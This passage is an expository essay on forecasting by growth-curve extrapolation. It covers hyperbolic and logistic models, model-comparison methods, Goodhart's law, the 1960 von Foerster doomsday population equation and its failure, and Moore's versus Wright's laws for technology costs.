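# Extrapolating growth models to forecast technological acceleration: how good fits mislead, and how researchers choose when the data cannot

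## Growth curves that agree on the past and part in the future

Growth-curve extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting an equation to its past values and extending the curve into the future. Demographers have applied it to world population, economists to world output, engineers to the cost of technologies and, more recently, AI researchers to the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. The method is most contentious where people expect growth to speed up, because curves that fit the same past almost equally well may diverge widely afterward. In 1960, for example, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted two thousand years of population estimates with an equation that reaches infinity in November 2026.

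Most of these forecasts use one of a few curves. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises and the doubling time shrinks. Its usual form is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called the finite-time singularity. A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first and levels off at a ceiling. Since no physical quantity becomes infinite, real growth must depart from a hyperbolic curve before the singularity, but the equation doesn't specify how long before.

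### The equations

Write y for the quantity, t for time in years and g for the growth rate, meaning the yearly increase as a share of the level. Exponential growth follows

dy/dt = s·y

with the solution y = y₀·e^(s·t), where y₀ is the starting level. The growth rate equals s at every date. At 3% a year the quantity doubles every 23 years, whether it starts at a thousand or a billion.

Hyperbolic growth adds one exponent:

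dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives g = s·y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, links the growth rate to the level. If B = 0, growth is exponential again; if B = 0.5, quadrupling y doubles the growth rate. Roodman's statistical study of world output, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), repeats an argument from the 1960 paper about what a positive B would mean. Two populations that each grow at rate s also grow at rate s when counted together, so a theory of exponential growth needs no contact between their members. Hyperbolic growth does need contact, for instance because people copy one another's innovations and a larger population has more of them to copy.

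The time to infinity follows in a few lines. Differentiating g = s·y^B gives dg/dt = s·B·y^(B−1)·dy/dt. Because dy/dt equals g·y, the right-hand side becomes B·(s·y^B)·g, and therefore

dg/dt = B·g²

The level has dropped out: the growth rate and B alone fix the future path of growth. Dividing by g² shows that 1/g falls by exactly B every year. The time for growth to rise from g to some higher rate G is then

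(1/B)·(1/g − 1/G)

and as G goes to infinity this becomes 1/(B·g), the time left until the singularity. Roodman writes the same date in terms of the level, as y₀^(−B)/(s·B).

Because 1/g falls in a straight line, the first doubling of the growth rate takes half of the time until the curve reaches infinity, the next doubling takes half of what remains, and so on. Growth therefore stays modest for most of the path. With an initial growth rate of 3% a year and B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for the world economy, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Growth reaches 6% after 30 years and 30% only after 54 or 55. The table compares this curve with an exponential that starts from the same level and growth rate.

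| Years from the start | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | Hyperbolic ÷ exponential | Growth rate on the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.03 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.07 | 1.14 | 4.5% |
| 40 | 3.32 | 7.11 | 2.1 | 8.8% |
| 50 | 4.48 | 23.8 | 5.3 | 17% |
| 60 | 6.05 | about 4,300 | about 700 | 300% |

After ten years the hyperbolic curve is about 3% higher, less than the error in most historical estimates of output or population. This comparison overstates how well data can distinguish the two curves, because it fixes the exponential's growth rate at 3%. A researcher fitting an exponential can adjust both its rate and its starting level, and can thereby keep it within about 1.3% of this hyperbola from ten years before the start to ten years after. Small errors in B also move the singularity a long way. Roodman puts the standard error of his estimate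 of B at 0.05, and a change of two standard errors in either direction moves the singularity in this example from 61 years away to 51 or 74.

The logistic curve departs from the exponential on the other side:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

Here K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when y is tiny. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013), a paper on models of animal populations, gives the solution as y = K·y₀·e^(r·t) / (K − y₀ + y₀·e^(r·t)) and treats the exponential as the case in which K becomes arbitrarily large. If E is the exponential that the logistic curve closely follows in its earliest phase, the solution simplifies to y = E/(1 + E/K), and its fractional shortfall from the exponential, (E − y)/E, is exactly y/K.

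A logistic curve thus lies 1% below the matching exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at 50%. If measurement errors are around 5%, an analyst can hardly detect the ceiling before the quantity reaches 5% of it. By then the midpoint, where the yearly increase peaks, is only about four of the original doubling times away. Here too, fitting makes the ceiling harder to detect, because a slightly lower r absorbs much of the early shortfall. Ceilings of a hundred times and ten thousand times today's level would have produced practically the same record.

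Experience with real data agrees with the algebra. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that logistic curves often fit past data impressively but tend to predict poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it, because observations from the growth phase contain little information about the slowing. Forecasters who wait for such data can estimate the ceiling reliably, but by about then the forecast is no longer of much interest.

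Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, measured how uncertain the fitted parameters of epidemic curves are. They used three nested models: the exponential dC/dt = r·C, a generalised version dC/dt = r·C^p with p between 0 and 1, and a logistic version that multiplies the generalised one by (1 − C/K). (With p above 1, the generalised equation would be hyperbolic.) For each set-up, they generated artificial data from known parameters, added noise and refitted the model, repeating this 500 times. Their index is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the upper and lower ends of a parameter's confidence interval, so a value of 1 means a tenfold difference. The index generally fell as the data window lengthened and tended to rise when the researchers had to estimate several parameters at once. A curve can fit the observations closely while individual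 parameters, including its upper limit K, remain uncertain. Karami and colleagues caution that a narrow interval may contain the true value less often than its confidence level implies.

### How researchers compare fitted curves

The basic measure of fit is the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data when its parameters are set to their best values. Likelihood alone always favours more flexible models. The exponential is a special case of both the hyperbolic equation (B = 0) and the logistic one (K infinite), so either will fit the same data at least as well as the exponential, and nearly always slightly better, whatever process produced the data.

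Penalties for extra parameters correct for this. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) equals 2k − 2·ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln n, where n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. To justify B, the hyperbolic model has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 under AIC, or by about 2 under BIC with fifty observations. These penalties are a sensible guard against needless complexity. But they don't help with the choice that matters most to a forecaster, between a hyperbolic curve that explodes and a logistic curve that levels off, because both curves have the same number of parameters and so receive the same penalty.

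A more direct approach is to measure how well a model predicts observations left out of the fit. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher removes one data point, fits the model to the rest, records the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the missing point, and repeats this for every point in the set. The sum of these logarithms is a held-out predictive score. Researchers can use it to compare models of different complexity, since an overfitted model predicts the left-out points badly.

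Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, studied when differences in cross-validation scores can be trusted. They found that the comparison is unreliable, and its usual standard error often too small, when the models make similar predictions, when they fail to account for outliers in the data, or when there are few observations. In one simulation, with 2,000 artificial data sets of 128 observations each, the estimated advantage of one model over a near-equal rival was strongly and negatively correlated with its real advantage, so the model tended to look best on the data sets where it actually did worst against its rival. Comparisons of growth curves tend to meet all three conditions, because the rival curves nearly coincide over the historical record, wars and epidemics produce outliers, and the series may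 have only a few dozen points.

The test also has a more basic limitation, which a larger data set would not remove. Sivula and colleagues aim to estimate predictive accuracy on new data from the same process as the old, and they leave shifts in the data aside. In a growth series, the test therefore measures how well a model interpolates. If a researcher drops 1950 from a record that runs from 1900 to 2000, any smooth curve that passes near the observations for 1949 and 1951 will do well on the missing year. A high score is good evidence about the shape of the curve between 1900 and 2000, but it has almost no bearing on 2060, when the level under one model is far above anything in the record.

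A hindcast is closer to real forecasting. The researcher fits each model only to early data, say up to 1980, and scores its forecasts against the later years. This tests extrapolation, but only as far as the record extends. For the two curves in the table, a ten-year hindcast would have to detect a gap of 3%. Hindcasts from successive starting dates reuse much of the same data, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent trials. The modeller also usually knows what happened in the later years, which can influence which models they choose to test.

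When the data cannot settle which model is right, forecasters' conclusions depend on their priors, the probabilities they give to models or parameters before considering the data. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two models after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two models. If this ratio is 2 in favour of hyperbolic growth, a forecaster who gave hyperbolic growth a 10% probability moves to 18%, and one who started at 50% moves to 67%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree widely. Priors also matter for estimates of where growth will level off. Data with 5% errors count against ceilings less than roughly twenty times the present level, since these would already have bent the curve visibly, but they do not change the relative weights a forecaster gives to ceilings of a hundred, a thousand or a million times the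 present level.

A forecast that growth will level off needs a reason just as much as a forecast that it will explode. The 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that people who expect the trend in AI capabilities to flatten before it reaches some alarming height should either model its causes, such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, or treat the trend as a black box and explain why they do not default to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted some number of years will probably last about as many more. Using one common version of the rule, the essay gives a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years, the figure for a trend seven years old. The demand for a model is fair, but Lindy's law is only another prior, and the essay admits to not knowing what the rule's assumed probability distribution would mean for AI.

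### Shocks that carry over from year to year

All the scores above depend on an assumption about how observations deviate from the curve. It is convenient to assume that these errors are independent, but in growth series they rarely are. A plague that kills a tenth of a population lowers the count in that year and every year after, because later growth starts from the survivors.

Suppose that random shocks move growth by about two percentage points a year and that each shock permanently changes the level. After ten years, the shocks will typically have moved the level by 2% × √10, or roughly 6%, which is twice the gap between the hyperbolic and exponential curves in the table. An analyst who assumes independent errors treats the ten displaced observations as ten separate pieces of evidence about the curve's shape, even though a single early shock may account for most of them. The resulting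 confidence intervals are too narrow, and a model comparison can strongly favor one curve when the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 39-week outbreaks with a model that included chance events, producing 500 data sets at each of three noise levels. They fitted the corresponding model without chance events to each set twice, once using weekly case counts and once using cumulative totals, which carry each week's error into all later weeks. The estimates of how many people each case infects were about right on average with either kind of data, but with cumulative totals, intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time contained it about 25% of the time. Accumulation also smooths a series, so the curves fitted to cumulative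 totals seemed to fit better than they really did.

The same habit appears in published work on the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2015. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* collected 16 national estimates of the same infection number. The median confidence interval was about 85% narrower among the 11 models that used cumulative counts than among the five that used separate counts, such as weekly ones. The groups are small and the models differ in other ways, but the difference is in the direction the simulation suggests.

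Roodman raises a related objection to earlier fits of the hyperbolic equation to economic history, which added an independent random error to each observation of a deterministic equation. If growth over five years follows the equation plus a shock, then growth over ten years comes from applying that rule twice, and the first shock passes through the nonlinear equation before the second arrives. The result differs from a ten-year rule with one simple error, which is what nonlinear least squares applies to data spaced ten years apart. The method is therefore inconsistent with itself, and Roodman thinks it plausible that researchers end up describing a process prone to extreme outcomes with an error term that makes extremes look very rare. His remedy is to put the randomness inside the growth process, and King and colleagues recommend a similar one. This also makes misfit easier to see. When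 King and colleagues did this for Ebola, simulations from the fitted model varied more from week to week than the real counts did in Guinea and Liberia, a sign that the model had missed something about how the disease spread.

### Goodhart's law and the edge of the data

A relation can hold within the observed range and fail beyond it, and much of the vocabulary for such failures comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later generalisation that *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern. That paper applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks and adds that a high score cannot show how a model will perform once the distribution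 shifts, because a benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution. The same limit applies to growth records.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms grouped under Goodhart's law. In its set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so they use a metric M as a substitute and keep only the options for which M exceeds some threshold. In forecasting, G might be how accurately a curve predicts the future, and M how well it fits past data.

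In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. If a researcher tries twenty equally good growth curves and keeps the one with the best score, chance alone will place that score, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the curve's real merit. If the curves differ in merit, and merit and luck are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average curve is luck. The remedy is to expect less of the winner than its score suggests, and to ask how many curves were tried.

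*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) ties the harm from a harder search to how the tail of the error's distribution compares with the tail of the goal's. Harder selection keeps improving the result while large values of the goal are more common than equally large errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection first stops helping and then does damage, because more of the top-scoring options owe their scores to freak errors. A search through very flexible curves risks this damage, since a flexible curve can match a short record by accident and take almost any path afterward.

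The extremal variant of Goodhart's law bears most directly on extrapolation. It occurs when the metric moves into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. One of the two causes Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish is model insufficiency, in which the researcher has learned a simplified relation that is approximately right in the observed region, but whose error grows outside it. Their example is someone who fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small wherever there are data. Fitting an exponential to the early part of a logistic curve is the same mistake, with −r·y²/K as the neglected term. This term cancels 1% of the exponential growth when y is a hundredth of the ceiling K, and all of it when y reaches K.

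The other is a change of regime, in which the researcher may have the relation exactly right for the observed region, but a different process governs the region beyond. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a perfect model of the lower air still goes wrong higher up. More precise measurement can expose an insufficient model. With errors of 0.1% instead of 5%, for example, the ceiling of a logistic curve would be detectable when the curve had reached a thousandth of that ceiling. But better data from the old regime don't help forecasters anticipate a change of regime. Only knowledge of the mechanism or observations from beyond the boundary can do that.

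Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining variants involve someone who acts on the system. In the causal variant, the intervention changes the relation. For example, builders might put up so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind they had measured. In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the metric to pursue their own goals, including by gaming measures that have become targets.

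*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to the Garrabrant post from which the classification grew, argues that the regressional variant does not belong under Goodhart's name. If taller people are on average better at basketball all the way up the scale, then height is as good a measure among the very tall as among everyone else, though it will not pick out the single best player. The measure was imperfect from the start and has not collapsed. The objection is sound as a reading of Goodhart's sentence, but it does not change the arithmetic of the twenty curves.

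Garrabrant's post gave the human taste for sugar as an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because sugar correlated with nutrition while it was scarce but not once people could have as much as they liked. One commenter objected that extrapolating beyond one's data is not Goodharting. He wanted to keep the word for cases in which the signal or the thing it stands for stays within the familiar range and the two still diverge, as when artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from calories. Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between the data and the new environment is not enough. But he argued that if the environment differs because the proxy has become large, and the proxy has become large because someone is optimising for it, then the optimisation has caused the failure and it counts as Goodharting.

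Most growth forecasts that fail are plain extrapolation errors, not the result of people targeting a measure. World population, for example, grew without anyone trying to raise the output of an equation. AI developers, however, do work to raise benchmark scores, and their effort pushes the scores out of the range in which they tracked ability. The looser term "Goodhart-style failure" covers both cases, in which a relation that held in ordinary conditions breaks down once people rely on it outside those conditions or turn it into a target.

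## The 1960 equation that sent world population to infinity in 2026

The forecast for November 2026 came from the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, where the physicist Heinz von Foerster worked with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists often described population growth with a logistic curve, which fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) accepted that curve for creatures that cannot communicate well and so compete for a limited supply, with each new arrival making life harder for the rest. But people, they argued, can form coalitions. As the links between people multiply, humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may then improve living conditions for everyone.

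The authors used the word productivity for births minus deaths per person, a, and let it rise with the number of people, N:

a = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of the singularity and K sets the scale. The growth rate in any year is k divided by the number of years left until t₀.

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, but left 1958 out of the calculation. The figures came from a United Nations bulletin, demographers' books, encyclopedias, almanacs and a 1906 *Harper's Book of Facts*. They dropped any that looked like copies of others. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, with a typical error of 7% per observation. A k close to 1 means that productivity depends strongly on N, since doubling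 the population doubles its growth rate, although the paper describes the dependence as weak.

A deviation of 7% is a very good fit for two thousand years of rough population estimates. The stated precision of the date is less convincing, because the 1960 paper reported no score for any rival equation and its margin of 5.5 years assumes that the errors are independent. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online reconstruction, finds that a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. That curve implies population growth of about 1.5% in 2020, compared with about 15% on the original one. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes a similar exercise by Johansen and Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, for which the best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The date can be moved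 later without making the fit much worse if the exponent is also raised.

### What the authors meant by the date

The choice of day was a joke. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, a Friday that year. The paper has other such jokes. Its authors ran the equation backward and found a population of one about 200 billion years ago, far longer ago than any estimate of the universe's age allows. They conceded that the assumption of communicating people loses some of its meaning that far back.

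Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published soon after the paper, explained that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population but used the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. The paper's subtitle predicts an infinite population only if growth continues on the pattern of the previous two thousand years. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children. It mentioned taxes on larger families as one suggestion already in circulation.

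*Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* goes further and says the real implication of the 1960 paper was that the centuries-old pattern was about to end. That reading gives the authors too much credit for foresight. They wanted the pattern to end but expected that to be extraordinarily difficult. They also expressed considerable confidence that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations, which by their own count of a hundred generations in two thousand years meant until about 2020.

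They also defended the extrapolation's reliability by calculating how well earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the errors shrink largely because the date gets closer. The calculation compares earlier estimates of the date with the 1960 estimate, rather than with an observed event as a hindcast usually would, so it can show only that the fit was stable.

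A further argument was that the forecast reached only 4% beyond the last observation. This is true in calendar years, since the forecast added 67 years to two thousand. But growth in this equation depends on the number of people, which the forecast extended from under three billion to infinity.

### Letters, projections and forecasts

*Science* printed eleven pages of correspondence in March 1961. The critics included William Howland, Marvin Shinbrot, and Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961, *Doomsday*). Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied in the same issue, and a second exchange, with the demographer Ansley Coale, followed in June. Umpleby's list of the main documents, *Papers on World Population*, also includes a note by the three from April 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

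Both sides cared about the distinction in that title between a projection and a forecast. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Demographers generally preferred to call their work projections, which left users to decide whether the assumptions were plausible. For example, Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, observed that world population was passing four billion and would double twice, to about 15 billion, by 2050 if the present rate continued. The 1960 equation reaches 15 billion in 2014. Keyfitz's calculation assumes that the growth rate stays constant, while von Foerster's assumes that the rate keeps increasing according to the same law, and neither assumption follows from the population record.

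The two camps also disagreed about what drives growth. Demographers worked with fertility and mortality, usually country by country. The natural scientists added communication and, with it, people's ability to enlarge their own resources, and they preferred to fit a single curve to the world total. The demographers' approach had the advantage that researchers can observe fertility and mortality separately and explain them. However, the natural scientists' equation performed well for many years.

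### Ahead of schedule

The mathematician James Serrin returned to the question in a 1975 letter to *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?". Stuart Umpleby answered in 1987 with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The physicist Richard Fowler also used the same law in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), which made the yearly increase depend on the square of the population, as in the 1960 equation with k = 1.

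The table shows why the equation still seemed sound. It compares the populations calculated with the 1960 constants to the United Nations milestones listed by Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) and to the World Bank's figure for 2023, which Yakovenko uses. The equation's values are for the middle of each year, and each growth rate is the average since the previous row.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual against equation | Growth, equation | Growth, actual |
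|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | +7% | – | – |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 | +12% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | +6% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | −42% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.06 | −85% | 12.5% | 1.2% |

The equation implies annual growth of 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and about 15% in 2020. United Nations estimates put actual growth in 2020 at slightly under 1%. If the population grows at about that rate from the World Bank's mid-2023 count, it will be roughly 8.3 billion in October 2026, five weeks before the Friday on which the equation makes it infinite. The equation gives about 1.7 trillion for that same week in October.

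Both checks came while population was above the curve. But between 1974 and 1987 population grew more slowly than the equation required, and its lead halved. A population above the curve can stay there for years after its growth rate has dropped too low, and the total fell below the curve only in the early 1990s. A check of growth rates would have found the problem sooner than a check of totals did.

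This also explains why researchers disagree about when the law failed. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure to 1960, and *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* dates it to the early 1970s. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the growing divergence became evident in the late 1970s, after which demographers marginalized the equation. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the escape from doomsday around 2000. Writers tend to find an earlier break when they look at growth rates than when they compare population totals with a fitted curve. The choice of curve also matters, because one refitted to newer data already includes part of the slowdown.

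### What changed when fertility fell

Demographers call the change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first while families remain large, so population growth speeds up. Later, birth rates fall as well and growth slows. Much of the acceleration that made the hyperbola look right in the 20th century happened during the first half of this sequence.

The 1960 argument was that more people produce better technology, better technology improves living conditions, and better conditions raise the population growth rate. The first two steps held up well, but the third later failed. Parents in one country after another began to have fewer children than their income and food supply would have allowed, so prosperity continued to rise without making the population grow faster.

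World totals up to 1960 gave little hint of this, partly because they combined countries at different stages of the demographic transition. The authors had chosen world totals to smooth out local fluctuations and migration. The transition had begun in parts of Europe around the end of the 18th century, and by 1960 the industrial countries had been through most of it. Adding them to the rest of the world, where death rates were falling and birth rates were still high, hid the best available evidence about what would happen next. The total also combines births and deaths into a single number. Two populations can both grow at 2%, one with many births and deaths and the other with few of each, and have very different futures.

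The paper contains enough information to set a limit on its own equation. It states that halving the birth rate would stop population growth, so births must have been about twice deaths, and growth about half the birth rate. If growth was 2% a year, births came to roughly 4% of the population. Even with no deaths, the population could not then have grown faster than 4% a year unless people had more children, and the equation passes 4% in 2002. With the equation's own growth rate for 1960, 1.5%, the limit is 3%, which the equation reaches in 1994. The equation therefore had to fail by about the turn of the century unless fertility rose. Its past success could not have revealed this, because the limit comes from how people reproduce and growth had never reached it.

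Some contemporaries did look at causes. *The Numbers Game*, a chapter written against the doomsday literature, called the usual arithmetic misleadingly simple and pointed to signs that social forces would curb growth in the fastest-growing populations within a few decades. This was the better forecast, although the record of world totals did not favour it. Golosovsky suggests the transition may be a phase transition, like the freezing of water, rather than a gradual crossover. Either way, it is a regime change in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

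### One law or several

The slowdown shows that the equation did not hold after 1960. Yakovenko's refit, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2023, questions whether it held for the two thousand years before. He uses a growth rate with a constant part and a part that rises with population:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first term dominates while population is small, so growth starts out exponential and becomes hyperbolic as population grows and the second term dominates. Yakovenko finds almost pure exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years, the constant T. (His abstract gives T as 2,080, but his other constants agree with 2,800.) Growth then gradually became superexponential. The same curve fits until about 1700, and if population had stayed on it, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, with a singularity in 3130.

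From around 1700 the data follow a steeper curve, on which the yearly increase for a given population is about four times as large. This curve soon becomes hyperbolic, with a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko therefore confirms von Foerster's date to within a few years, but only with data from the last three centuries. A forecaster who fitted his equation to all the data before 1700 would have been wrong by 1,100 years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have come within 110.

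Much of the disagreement is about how many people lived in antiquity. The 1960 equation and Yakovenko's fit both give about 0.58 billion for 1700, but for the year 1 the equation gives about 95 million and Yakovenko's curve about 190 million. If the lower figure is right, population grew sixfold in those seventeen centuries and one hyperbola can cover the whole period. If population only tripled, as the higher figure implies, the later acceleration needs a new curve. No census can settle which figure is right. The single law therefore depended partly on the estimates available in 1960, and different estimates could also revise the break at 1700.

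Other refits divide history differently. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds three hyperbolic episodes, from 10,000 to 500 BC, AD 500 to 1200 and AD 1400 to 1950, with transitions between them. In this account, early growth was also hyperbolic, and growth did not change dramatically at the Industrial Revolution. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* defends the 1960 law, but only for the first 290 years of the industrial era. All three refits reject a single equation for the whole record and agree that growth was hyperbolic just before the slowdown. They disagree on where the breaks fall, and adding breaks always improves a fit.

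Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. But the same proportion would also appear if population had grown for other reasons and each additional person had burned fuel. His estimated crossover date, 1693, is also early for large-scale coal burning to have caused the change.

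For the years since 2000, he adds a cutoff to keep the curve finite:

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

With τ = 32 years, the curve peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. This follows from the form of the cutoff, which makes the curve symmetrical around t₀, the date when the old hyperbola would have reached infinity. The curve must therefore peak on that date and then fall as fast as it rose. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier applied a similar cutoff to the yearly increase instead of the total, and his curve levels off. Yakovenko rejects that version because its yearly increase peaks at the singularity date, whereas the actual increase was already falling by the early 2000s. That is evidence against Kapitza's curve, but it does not show that population will peak in 2030.

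United Nations demographers, who project births and deaths separately, expected in their 2024 report that population would peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko notes that they have been moving their projected peak closer, and his project page, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, still included the 2030 prediction in February 2026. His curve matches the 2023 count almost exactly but gives about 3.3 billion for 1960, which is about 9% too high. If population has kept growing at a little under 1% a year since 2023, it passed the curve's ceiling of 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

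## Falling technology costs: does time or production drive them?

Technology costs are easier to study than world population, which has only one history, and it took decades to see that the 1960 equation had failed. For costs, researchers have yearly figures for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and can use the early part of each record to forecast the later part. The rival curves differ less than a hyperbola and an exponential do. Both describe steadily falling costs, but one attributes the fall to time and the other to production.

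### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its generalised form, Moore's law makes the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, y, fall exponentially with time:

y = y₀·e^(−m·t)

Here m is the yearly rate of decline. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, proposed in 1936 that cost instead falls as a power of cumulative production x, the number of units made so far:

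y = c·x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−w). Wright found w = 1/3 for aircraft, so each doubling cut the cost by about 20%. The usual explanation is learning by doing, meaning that people get better at making something as they make more of it. Under Moore's law, costs fall at the same rate over time however much people produce.

Devendra Sahal noticed that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. If x = x₀·e^(g·t), Wright's law becomes

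y = c·x₀^(−w)·e^(−w·g·t)

which is Moore's law with m = w·g. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked this on 62 technologies. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w clustered tightly around m/g.

The laws still give different forecasts if the growth rate of production changes. Suppose that cumulative production has been growing at a continuous rate of 30% a year and the cost has been falling at 10%, so that w = 1/3. The table shows the cost after ten more years as a share of today's cost.

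| Production over the next ten years | Rise in cumulative production | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production keeps growing at 30% a year | 20-fold | 37% | 37% |
| Yearly output stays at today's level | 4-fold | 37% | 63% |
| Cumulative production grows at 45% a year | 90-fold | 37% | 22% |

A government that subsidises a young industry to make its product cheaper is relying on the last column being correct. But most historical records resemble the first row, where the columns agree.

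Fluctuations in output do little to help separate the laws, because cumulative production adds up all past output, which averages most of them away. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives an example from US Army Air Forces contracts between January 1942 and January 1944. The standard deviation of the monthly growth rate was 4.7 percentage points for production but only 0.6 for cumulative production. Time and cumulative production are then almost interchangeable as explanations in a regression that includes both, and small changes in the data can alter how much of the fall in costs is attributed to each.

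Causation can also run backward, because falling prices attract buyers and so raise production. Lafond and colleagues set out a model of this by the economist William Nordhaus. Cost falls by a per year for reasons unrelated to production, and also falls with cumulative production with exponent b. Demand grows by d per year on its own, and by a further ε% for every 1% fall in price. If production grows exponentially, a regression of cost on cumulative production alone gives

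w = (a + b·d)/(a·ε + d)

which equals the true learning exponent b only if a is zero. Suppose that learning has no effect at all (b = 0), that a and d are both 5%, and that ε is 1. Production then grows at 10% a year while cost falls at 5%, and the regression gives w = 0.5, as if each doubling of production cut costs by 29%. A subsidy based on that estimate would buy no cost reduction.

### What the hindcasts found

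Nagy and colleagues compared six equations: Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's law (which uses yearly instead of cumulative production), a combination of Goddard's and Wright's laws, and Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's. Their 62 records covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products, and spanned 10 to 39 years. They tested each equation with hindcasts from successive starting years.

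They dropped Nordhaus's combination from the final comparison. It fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors, which they took as a sign of overfitting. It was the only equation that tried to measure the effects of time and production separately, and its failure is what we would expect from Sahal's observation.

Nagy and colleagues analysed 37,745 forecast errors from the other five equations. They measured each error as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost. The square root of the error's size grew roughly linearly with the length of the forecast, starting between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the equation, and rising by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. A typical forecast was therefore off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 3 after twenty.

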